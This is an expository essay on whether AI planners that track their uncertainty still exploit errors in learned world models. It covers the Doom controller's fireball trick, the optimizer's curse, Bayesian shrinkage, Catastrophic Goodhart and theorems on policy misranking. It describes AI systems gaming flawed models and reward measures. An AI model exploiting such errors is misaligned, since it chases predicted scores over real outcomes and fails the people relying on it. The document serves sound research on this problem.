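# Would an advanced AI planner that knows its uncertainty still exploit errors in its own world model?

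## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI systems choose their actions using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, and a planner, which searches for actions the world model predicts will turn out well. Learned models contain errors, so the planner may choose a plan because the world model overestimates how well it will turn out. The plan then does worse in reality than predicted, a failure researchers call model exploitation. Engineers have worked on the problem since at least the 1990s, but they still disagree about whether it would affect a much more capable agent, particularly one that tracks its uncertainty about its own model.

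In a well-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and used them to train one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies in it. Together the networks formed an imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside this imitation.

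In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These tricks don't work in the real game, so a policy that relies on them fails there. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this mainly to the controller reaching situations unlike those in the training data, where the predictions were wrong. They had also given the controller the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to letting a player see inside the game engine.

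Their remedy was to make the imitation more random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the predicted next frame varies, and at higher temperatures the imagined fireballs behave less predictably, so that a trick which depends on one quirk of the model works less reliably. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, trained controllers at five temperatures and then tried each in the real game:

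| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire whatever the player does, so almost any controller gets a near-perfect score and the search has no flaw to exploit. The scores also vary widely from run to run (the standard deviation at 1.15 is 556). The middle column alone is a poor guide to choosing a temperature, because it makes 0.10 look best even though that setting did poorly in the real game.

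*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, compares this case with agents that exploited hand-written simulators. In one example, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes because the physics code let them push themselves along without touching the ground. A programmer who sees such a bug can fix it, but a learned model's errors are harder to list because they can occur anywhere the training data were thin.

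### How search makes an error worse

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. To judge one, a planner can run it inside the world model: start from some situation, let the policy choose an action, let the model predict the result, and repeat. The imagined sequence of steps is a rollout. Each step brings a reward, and the return is the total, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because chance plays a part, planners compare policies by expected return, the average over many possible rollouts:

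J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. In the Doom task, each step survived earns one point, so the score is the number of steps survived.

Some planners run a new search before every action. Ha and Schmidhuber's system instead searched in advance for a controller. It tested 64 candidates at a time, ran each through 16 rollouts, and generated the next batch from the better ones. Both kinds of search can exploit errors in the model because they select whatever the model rates highest.

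Suppose a world model is about right on 999 plans out of 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by enough to rank it first. Someone choosing at random picks the overrated plan about once in a thousand tries, but a search that scores all the plans and takes the top one picks it every time. The model's average accuracy, which is what the usual tests measure, is the same in both cases.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, encountered this problem with simulated walking and swimming robots. The standard defences against overfitting were not enough, they explain, because these keep a model accurate on data like its training data, whereas the search for a better policy leads to situations where data are scarce. They also tried ending the search once the policy stopped improving from new starting positions, but this only partly helped, because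 the same model scored the policy and tended to repeat its mistakes.

Long rollouts compound the model's errors because each prediction starts from the previous one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with rollouts of various lengths, each starting from a situation the robot had actually been in. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from, but single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit of using a model.

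### Ignorance, randomness and two kinds of planner

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data. For example, it may be unclear whether a particular die is loaded, but enough throws will show whether it is. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, such as the throw of a fair die, which stays unpredictable however many throws one has watched.

Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting mixes up randomness in the game with the model's lack of knowledge. Their network predicts a range of possible next frames, but a single network gives only one estimate of how wide that range should be. Raising the temperature widens the range using one setting for the whole game, whether a situation appears thousands of times in the training data or not at all. This makes exploits harder to find but doesn't indicate to the planner where the model lacks knowledge.

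In this respect their agent was a point-estimate planner, meaning that it treated one best-guess model as if it were true. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) explain the problem with this in *PILCO*, which presents a method for teaching robots from very little data. Many curves can pass through a handful of data points, so if a planner commits to one of them, its predictions away from the data are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence". PILCO instead plans with the whole posterior, which is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible models after seeing its data.

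A planner that does this in full is a Bayesian planner. It picks the policy with the highest expected return averaged over all the models it considers possible, weighted by their probability:

choose π to maximise Σₘ P(m | data) · Jₘ(π)

where Jₘ(π) is the expected return of the policy if model m is true. Take a trick that would earn 2,000 points under one model in ten and 200 under the other nine, all ten being equally probable. Its average is 380. A plain plan that earns 900 under every model beats it easily, while a point-estimate planner that happened to hold the odd model would go for the trick. Averaging of this kind differs from pessimism, which marks down or forbids plans about which the model is uncertain. A Bayesian planner will gamble on an uncertain plan if the average favours it.

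*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) compared the two planners on a simulated cart that had to travel quickly to a target while balancing a pole. Both planners worked from the same 50 data points. The one that took the fitted model as correct succeeded when the cart started 12 units from the target, but dropped the pole from farther out because its best path led far outside the data. The one that averaged over the model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units. It kept the pole almost upright, close to what the data covered, and overshot the target rather than brake hard. It moved more aggressively as it gathered more data, and by the third trial it had roughly halved the penalty it was minimizing.

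This is one simulated task, and Schneider's planner only approximated a Bayesian one. It treated the model's error at each step as independent of the last, which Schneider admits is false. A model that misjudges the pole now will misjudge it in much the same way a moment later, and such persistent errors accumulate over a long rollout, whereas independent errors tend to cancel. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents NEUBAY, a method that accounts for persistent errors. NEUBAY learns from a fixed body of past data, draws one model at random for each rollout and keeps that model to the end, without applying a penalty for uncertainty.

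NEUBAY draws its models from an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data. Ensembles are a common stand-in for a posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) explains how a typical ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The spread of outcomes that each network predicts reflects randomness in the world, and the disagreement between networks reflects lack of data.

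### The two positions

On one view, exploitation is an artifact of single-guess models and naive planners. The Doom controller went wrong because nothing in the system detected that its best plan led into situations the model had not learned about. An agent that averages over a posterior would give such a plan a mediocre rating, and an advanced agent would surely do at least that much. Deisenroth and Rasmussen's diagnosis supports this view. Frauenknecht and colleagues, who work on robots, defend a moderate version, in which careful handling of uncertainty effectively mitigates exploitation. They assume a model flexible enough for disagreement within the ensemble to track real error. They add that researchers have done little on uncertainty estimates for models that work on compressed images, the type used in the Doom experiment.

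The opposing view is that strong optimisation against any learned model will continue to exploit its errors. An agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is also learned or approximated, so it has errors too, and a strong enough search will find plans that the agent confidently overrates. The agent may also face misspecification, which means that none of the models it considers possible is the true one. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that Bayesian models partly address the problem but don't fully solve it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a proof that exploitation is essentially unavoidable once an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies.

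### Disappointment and misranking

Part of this dispute is about the term "model exploitation", which has no single origin, according to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Researchers in the early 2010s wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error", ideas they had inherited from control theory. By 2018 Kurutach and colleagues were describing policies that exploit regions with too little data, and the phrase "model exploitation" became common after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues. The history is only half right to cite Schneider as a forerunner, because in Schneider's paper the engineer, rather than the policy, exploits the model's uncertainty estimates to keep a pole from falling.

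The term "model exploitation" has two meanings. Janner and colleagues use it for a large gap between the return the model predicts and the return the policy really earns. Frauenknecht and colleagues also define it by the size of this gap. In their bound, the real return is at least the predicted return minus some quantity C, and mitigating exploitation means keeping C small. When real returns fall short of predictions on average, the agent suffers systematic disappointment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by order instead of size, as a misranking in which the model predicts a higher return for one of two plans but the other plan's real return is higher.

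Either fault can occur without the other. Say the model predicts 100 points for plan A and 80 for plan B, but they actually earn 60 and 40. The planner picks A and gets 40 points less than predicted, yet A was still the better plan. Now say the model predicts 50 for A and 40 for B, but they actually earn 55 and 70. The planner picks A and gets slightly more than predicted, but B was the better plan. Carrying out A would not reveal the mistake. The fireball trick had both faults, because the model predicted far too high a score for it and ranked it above actually dodging the fireballs.

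Evidence about one fault therefore may not settle whether the other is present. Janner and colleagues found that the predicted and real returns of their trained hopper matched closely, and that on their other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. That is good evidence against disappointment when rollouts are short. But the comparison covered only the policy the search had chosen, so it cannot show whether the model had ranked a better policy below it. The Doom controller trained at temperature 1.15 did better in the real game than in the imitation, but that result has the same limit.

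Whether an agent that knows its uncertainty would still exploit its model depends on the fault. If its posterior is right, averaging over it removes disappointment on average, including the part due to the optimizer's curse (the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated, even when each estimate is unbiased). But the agent can still misrank plans. With little data, even a perfectly Bayesian planner will sometimes prefer the worse plan, and no better way of weighing the same data can rule that out. It loses almost nothing if the two plans are nearly equal, but confusing a safe plan with a ruinous one can be a disaster, even if its predictions are right on average.

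## Picking the best of many noisy estimates, and what a Bayesian correction removes

The optimizer's curse arises because picking the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a company's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Such a study might cost $50,000 where a complete one would cost millions, so its estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler assume these errors are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated studies, the estimates of any one option would average out to its true value (the figure that unlimited time and money would produce). A planner that searches a learned world model is in much the same position. Its estimate is the return the model predicts for a policy, and the true value is the policy's expected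 return in reality.

### Why the winner disappoints

If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate gets 0.85 less than expected on average. The average shortfall is 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the shortfall.

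Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows how to calculate the shortfall for any number of options. If F(x) is the probability that one estimate falls below x, and the errors are independent, the probability that all n estimates do is F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest estimate, whose mean is

∫ x · n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx

where f is the density of a single estimate. For normal errors this grows slowly, reaching only about 4.9 for a million options.

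The curse doesn't depend on normal errors or on equal true values, and Ben-Haim's notes include a short proof. Write μᵢ for the true value of option i and xᵢ for its estimate. Let j be the option with the highest estimate and k the option that is truly best. Then

xⱼ − μⱼ ≥ xⱼ − μₖ ≥ xₖ − μₖ

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than k, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the choice of k does not depend on the errors. So the average overestimate of the winner is at least zero.

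The curse is weaker when the options truly differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same noise as before. According to their *Correction* (2007), the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22. From the arithmetic, that figure seems to be the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, rather than the value of the option chosen. The difference of 0.32 would be what the chooser loses, on average, by picking the wrong option about a quarter of the time. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, finds that both gaps are used to define the "winner's curse", the older name for the same effect in auctions.

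The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks a high one whenever there is one. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average. Both cases come from Smith and Winkler, who were writing about business projects, but the same point applies to world models. Search exploits the errors that differ from plan to plan. A model that gets a robot's weight wrong may overrate every plan by a similar amount, which does little to change their ranking.

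### What changes when the planner conditions on its data

An estimate is unbiased if, with the true value held fixed, it equals that value on average. In symbols, E[xᵢ | μ] = μᵢ, where the bar means "given". A planner has the reverse problem, since it knows the estimates and wants the true values. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior, a probability distribution over the true values before any estimates come in, and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. The planner then ranks plans by their posterior means, the averages of their true values given everything the planner has seen.

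Write D for the data and mᵢ = E[μᵢ | D] for the posterior mean of plan i. This is the number that a Bayesian planner already computes for each policy. Let j now be the plan with the highest posterior mean. The data settle which plan that is, so once D is fixed there is no longer any chance involved in the choice, and j is simply one of the plans. Its true value therefore averages mⱼ, like that of any other plan with that posterior mean:

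E[mⱼ − μⱼ | D] = mⱼ − E[μⱼ | D] = 0

This is true for every possible D, so it is also true on average over all of them. The planner therefore expects no disappointment under its own beliefs.

The derivation never uses the fact that j has the highest posterior mean. The same result holds for any rule that picks a plan using only the data, or the data and a coin toss unrelated to the true values. If the posterior is right, a planner that searches a billion plans is no more prone to disappointment than one that searches ten. This is the strongest argument for the view that only naive planners exploit errors in their models.

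Many statisticians find this result odd, since standard practice is to correct a finding for the number of things the researcher tried. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, illustrates it with a simulated drug screen based on an earlier analysis by Philip Dawid. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn generated true effects for ten drugs and a noisy measurement of each. He picked a drug at random in half of the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. For a given measurement, the true effect was about the same on average in both groups. It rose by 0.19 per unit of measured effect for the random picks and by 0.20 for the highest-measured ones, where theory gives 0.2 for both. Once the measurement has been discounted for its noise, it therefore needs no further correction for having been the highest of ten.

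When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the discount has a simple form:

posterior mean = α · estimate + (1 − α) · prior mean, where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If they are equal, α is one half, and the planner moves each estimate halfway to the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The formula does not include the number of plans.

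### The conditions

Given its own beliefs, the planner expects zero disappointment, and the proof holds whatever those beliefs are. For the actual average to be zero too, the beliefs have to match the process that produces the true values and the estimates. The prior has to give the true frequencies of good and bad plans, and the noise model has to correctly describe how far estimates fall from true values and whether their errors are correlated. The planner also has to calculate the posterior mean exactly, since an approximation is another estimate with its own errors.

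A reader raised this last worry in a comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy. The reader objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, so the planner may face the same problem again. The planner avoids the problem if the conditions hold, because an exact posterior mean already accounts for all the information in the data about its likely error. Otherwise the objection is correct, and choosing the highest adjusted estimate will favour plans whose adjustment was too small.

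A correct prior has to describe how the true values relate to each other, as well as their average and spread. Senn shows this with a case in which one drug measures 3 and the others in its chemical family average 1. If the drugs' true effects are unrelated, the best guess for the top drug is 2, whether the chemists tested one drug or a hundred. If they tested a hundred and believe that all drugs in the family have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1, because the 99 other measurements of the same quantity outweigh this one. If they believe the effects are less closely related, the same measurements can give an answer slightly above 2. A planner has to make similar assumptions about how the success of one plan bears on the success of another.

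Estimating the spreads is also hard. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 essay about choosing between charities, the blogger titotal points out that an evaluator can't observe the charities' true effects, only a spread of estimates that mixes real differences with errors. In practice people rely on judgement. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns against adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top, since the factor already allows for some of the same luck.

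### Two hundred plans, half of them poorly understood

The correction matters most when some plans are harder to judge than others, as happens when a planner's model is based on plenty of data about some situations and very little about others. Suppose a planner is choosing among 100 plans that stay in familiar situations and 100 that lead to unfamiliar ones. In both groups, the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise in the planner's estimates has a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 3 for the unfamiliar ones.

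The estimates vary more than the true values, because the noise adds to the spread. Their standard deviation is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 in the familiar group and √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16 in the unfamiliar one. The highest of a hundred lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the shrinkage formula does the rest:

| | Familiar plans (noise 1) | Unfamiliar plans (noise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, on average | 3.5 | 7.9 |
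| Share of the estimate kept (α) | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Posterior mean of that plan | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Its true value, on average | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The naive planner compares an estimate of 3.5 for the best-looking familiar plan with 7.9 for the best-looking unfamiliar one, so it nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan. It expects a payoff of 7.9 and gets about 0.8. The Bayesian planner's corrected estimates are 1.8 and 0.8, so it nearly always picks a familiar plan and gets about the 1.8 it expects. The correction therefore removes an overestimate of about 7 and more than doubles the real payoff, provided the planner knows how noisy the estimates for each group are. A planner that assumed a noise level of 1 for both groups would make the same choices as the naive planner.

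Shrinkage would not have changed the choice within either group. If all the estimates are equally noisy and all the plans have the same prior, it pulls every estimate toward the prior mean by the same proportion, which does not change their order. With only the familiar plans to choose from, both planners would pick the same plan and get 1.8, although the naive one would have expected 3.5. The statistician Andrew Gelman is considering this sort of case in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) when he writes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the total value and that the decisions themselves are not bad. When noise differs between options, the decisions get worse too.

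titotal ran a similar test with 30 imaginary charities. All had true effects from the same distribution, but the errors for 15 "speculative" charities were four times as large as for the other 15. Picking the highest raw estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Of the two groups' top-ranked charities, it was usually the worse one. After shrinkage, the choice fell on a well-studied charity 90% of the time and was the better of the two 75% of the time. In a harsher example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on an AI alignment website, five actions are worth $10 each and the estimates have noise of $2, while five others are worth −$20 with noise of $100. Someone who trusts the estimates will pick one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

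Whether the Bayesian planner avoids unfamiliar plans depends on how large the noise is relative to the variation in true values. Suppose the unfamiliar plans' true values had a standard deviation of 3, so that some were very good and others very bad. The planner would then halve each estimate in that group, as it does in the familiar one. Its best unfamiliar plan would have a posterior mean of about 5.3, and the planner would be right to choose it.

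### When a very high estimate is a bad sign

In the cases so far, a plan with a higher estimate has had a higher expected value than one with a lower estimate and the same noise. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, with noting that picking the highest estimate remains the best strategy when true values and estimates are jointly normal and positively correlated. This can fail if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that they are usually modest but occasionally enormous, and the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A world model might have such errors if it were accurate nearly everywhere but contained a few bugs that each made it predict a huge return.

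Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the mechanism in their online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Each estimate can be treated as the sum of a true value and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, a very high estimate usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, because it is much rarer for either part to be extreme enough on its own. Among normally distributed values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5. With heavy tails, a very high estimate is more likely to come from one huge part than from two large ones. If the errors have the heavier tail, the huge part will nearly always be the error.

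*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about an agent that picks at random among options whose estimates exceed a threshold. If the errors have heavy tails and the tails of the true values are sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the chosen option falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises without limit. But if the tails of the errors are lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen option grows without limit as the threshold does. Moderate selection can still help in the heavy-tailed case. Thomas and Kwa describe an example in which the true value at first rises with the threshold, then declines as selection increasingly favors options with large errors.

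A Bayesian with the right noise model avoids this trap because it accounts for how much of a very high estimate is probably error. The table below gives the posterior mean of a plan's value for two kinds of error, when true values again follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One kind of error is normal with standard deviation 1. The other follows a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

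| Estimate | Posterior mean with normal errors | Posterior mean with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, the posterior mean of a plan's true value peaks at an estimate of about 2.5 and then falls. An estimate of 100 is almost certainly an error, so the Bayesian planner discards it and keeps its prior belief. Given a hundred such plans, a naive planner would typically choose one with an estimate in the tens and a true value close to zero. The Bayesian planner would instead choose a plan with an estimate near 2.5, worth about 0.75 on average. Here the correction changes the ranking of the plans even though they are all equally noisy.

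The middle column shows how much the correction depends on the noise model. Given an estimate of 100, a planner that assumes normally distributed errors would value the plan at 50, which is 50 standard deviations above the average plan. It considers an error of 50 exactly as improbable as a true value of 50, so it attributes half of the estimate to each.

Dawid (1973), in *Posterior expectations for large observations*, worked out conditions under which a Bayesian ends up ignoring an observation as it becomes more extreme. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the proofs that followed. When two sources of information, such as a prior and an estimate, conflict badly, the one with heavier tails loses its influence on the posterior. So if true values had heavier tails than errors, the planner would be right to believe an extreme estimate. O'Hagan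 and Pericchi caution that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those statisticians routinely use, and a posterior over neural networks is more complex still.

Whether a learned model's errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues investigated it for reward models, which are networks that learn from human ratings to score a language model's output. They had two reward models score tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, and a heavy tail would produce a far larger value. This is mild evidence of light tails in those two models. The result may not carry over to planners, because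 a reward model rates text all at once, whereas a world model's errors can build up over a long rollout.

Both theorems about thresholds also assume that errors are independent of true values, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Thomas and Kwa expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their essay objects more strongly that a measure usually works in the ordinary situations that inspired it and breaks down elsewhere, so its errors are nothing like random noise. For a world model, the situations where it breaks down are those with little training data. Thomas and Kwa note that without independence, optimisation can produce a plan that is worse than a random one, even if the estimates are unbiased. The zero-disappointment result doesn't assume independence, but when errors depend on true values, the planner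 has to know how they are related, which is harder to learn than the size of the errors.

### Wrong choices that cause no surprise on average

The usual measure of a wrong choice is regret, the difference in true value between the best plan and the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* observes that regret is zero exactly when the chooser picks the best option, regardless of how accurately it estimated that option's value.

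A Bayesian planner achieves the lowest expected regret possible given its data, as shown in an appendix to *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023), a paper on choosing actions using a fixed set of past data. Expected regret is the expected value of the best plan minus the expected value of the chosen plan. The planner's choice affects only the second term, so choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean minimises expected regret, though the minimum can still be well above zero.

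In the example with 200 plans, the best plan's true value averages about 2.7, but the Bayesian planner's choice is worth about 1.8, so the planner gives up roughly 1 even though its beliefs are perfect. The best plan is an unfamiliar one half the time, and the planner almost never picks those, so it misses the best plan about half the time or more. It can also choose wrongly between familiar plans with similar posterior means. If the means are 1.8 and 1.5, the second plan has a 38% chance of being better, in which case choosing the first is a misranking in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

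An average error of zero also doesn't rule out large errors in individual cases. The true value of the chosen plan varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it falls short half the time, and by more than 0.7 about one time in six. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* mainly concerns a bound on regret that holds with high confidence rather than on average.

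When errors have heavier tails, even a perfect Bayesian gains less from searching more plans. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, going from a hundred familiar plans to a thousand raises the average payoff from 1.8 to 2.3. With the Cauchy errors above, no estimate can raise a plan's posterior mean above about 0.75, so a planner with one estimate of each plan can't expect a higher payoff than that even if it searches a million plans. More accurate estimates also help. In the normal case, halving the noise on a hundred familiar plans raises the average payoff from 1.8 to 2.2, even though the average disappointment was already zero.

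## Why an inexact model misranks some plans

Even a perfect Bayesian planner sometimes puts two plans in the wrong order, because its data are limited. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves something more general, which is that nearly every inexact model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return in reality and Ĵ(π) for the return the model predicts. A model is exploitable, in the paper's sense, if the agent can choose from a set of policies that includes some pair π and π′ with

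J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′)

Only the order matters here, not the size of the model's errors.

### How a small error becomes a reversal

The simplest version of the argument uses a coin toss. Suppose plan A is the best available and plan Z the worst, both in reality and according to the model. (If the model gets either of these wrong, then ties aside, it has already misranked a pair.) Plan B's true return is 40% of the way from Z's to A's, but the model puts it at 60%. Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin at the start and carry out A or Z depending on the result. The expected return of this gamble is halfway between Z's and A's, both in reality and in the model. The model ranks B above the gamble, although the gamble is really better. Any error about B's relative position causes a misranking like this, because the agent can always bias the coin so that the gamble's expected return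 falls between B's true position and the model's estimate.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) used this argument for mistaken reward functions, and the new paper applies it to mistaken world models. The argument doesn't work for stationary policies, which fix the probability of each action in each situation, because randomizing once is different from randomizing at every step. In a hallway, someone who tosses a coin once to pick a direction and keeps going that way reaches one end, while someone who tosses again at every step wanders around the middle. For stationary policies, the proof instead uses small changes to the action probabilities.

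A delivery robot's policy might have two adjustable probabilities, one for taking a shortcut and one for recharging early. The model predicts that each extra percentage point of shortcuts adds 3 to the return and each extra point of early recharging adds 1, when the real gains are 1 and 3. The model correctly predicts that increasing either probability helps. But if the robot raises the shortcut probability by one point and lowers the early-recharging probability by two, the predicted return rises by 1 (3 − 2) and the real return falls by 5 (1 − 6).

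These rates of change make up the gradient of the return. If the predicted and real gradients point in different directions at even one policy, some small adjustment to that policy raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the model misranks the policies before and after the adjustment. The model can avoid this only if the gradients point the same way at every policy, and the paper proves that it then ranks all policies correctly. The proof relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which means that if the gradients point the same way throughout a small region, they do so everywhere.

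The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. On such a set, any two models (one of which can be reality) are exploitable relative to each other unless they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

Part of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, since two models that rank policies differently must disagree about some pair. The theorem also shows that the models can't differ only in ties, and that reversals occur in every region of policies, however small. Reversals therefore aren't limited to bad policies that no planner would consider, and the paper shows that they also occur among policies within any fixed margin of the best. These reversals may be small, though. If the model puts a group of policies within 1 point of the best, it can't favour the wrong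 one by more than 1 point, although the real difference may be larger.

The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies, because such a list has no open subset. The paper says that exploitation persists with finite lists too, but its counterexample doesn't support this. The counterexample has two states and three policies. Whatever the transitions are, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never does, and one does some of the time, so every possible model ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues proved that for nearly any finite list, some reward function differs from the true one in its ranking without reversing any pair. The counterexample does show that this guarantee has no direct equivalent for world models. With a finite list, an accurate enough model makes no reversals. If no predicted return is off by more than 1 point, the model can't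 reverse two policies whose real returns differ by more than 2.

### How large the reversals can be

Because tiny reversals are harmless, the paper also defines a relaxed version of exploitation with a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the worse policy's predicted return is higher than the better policy's by more than ε and its real return is lower by more than ε. Whether such reversals are possible depends on how far predicted returns can differ from real ones.

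The standard tool for this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states in the situation where it does worst. If the real chance of a fall is 1% and the model puts it at 2%, the error there is 0.01. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. If the model knows the rewards and they lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy

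|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δh(h − 1)

The bound grows with roughly the square of the horizon because a rollout can go wrong at any of h steps, and each mistake can spoil all the steps after it. For long horizons it exceeds the highest possible return, so it says nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts some errors more than once, since a rollout that has already left the true path can't leave it again. Their corrected bound is

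B = δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

and they give an example in which the error is exactly this large, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions.

The relaxed result follows quickly. In a misranked pair, the predicted gap and the real gap together equal the model's overestimate of one policy plus its underestimate of the other. That total is at most 2B, so the two gaps can't both exceed B. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest horizon at which no reversal larger than ε is possible, which the paper calls the safe horizon:

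H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A maximum error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. The table shows how large a reversal the bound permits at different horizons.

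| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Largest reversal if δ = 0.01 | Largest reversal if δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 910 | 91 |

A small example from the paper reaches these limits. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a state that gives no points and has no exit. One action carries no risk of falling and the other carries a 1% risk each time, but the model swaps these risks. With an effective horizon of 101 steps, always taking the safe action is worth 101 points and always taking the risky one is worth 50.5. A planner that trusts the model chooses the risky action and gets, on average, half the value it expects, although no probability in the model is off by more than one percentage point.

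Reversals are often much smaller than the bound allows, and a model's largest error is a poor guide to how badly it misranks policies. The paper also compares pairs of models of a three-state world, with an effective horizon of 10 and policies that have a single adjustable probability. In one pair, the largest error was 0.81 and the bound allowed a reversal of 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another pair, the largest error was only 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35.

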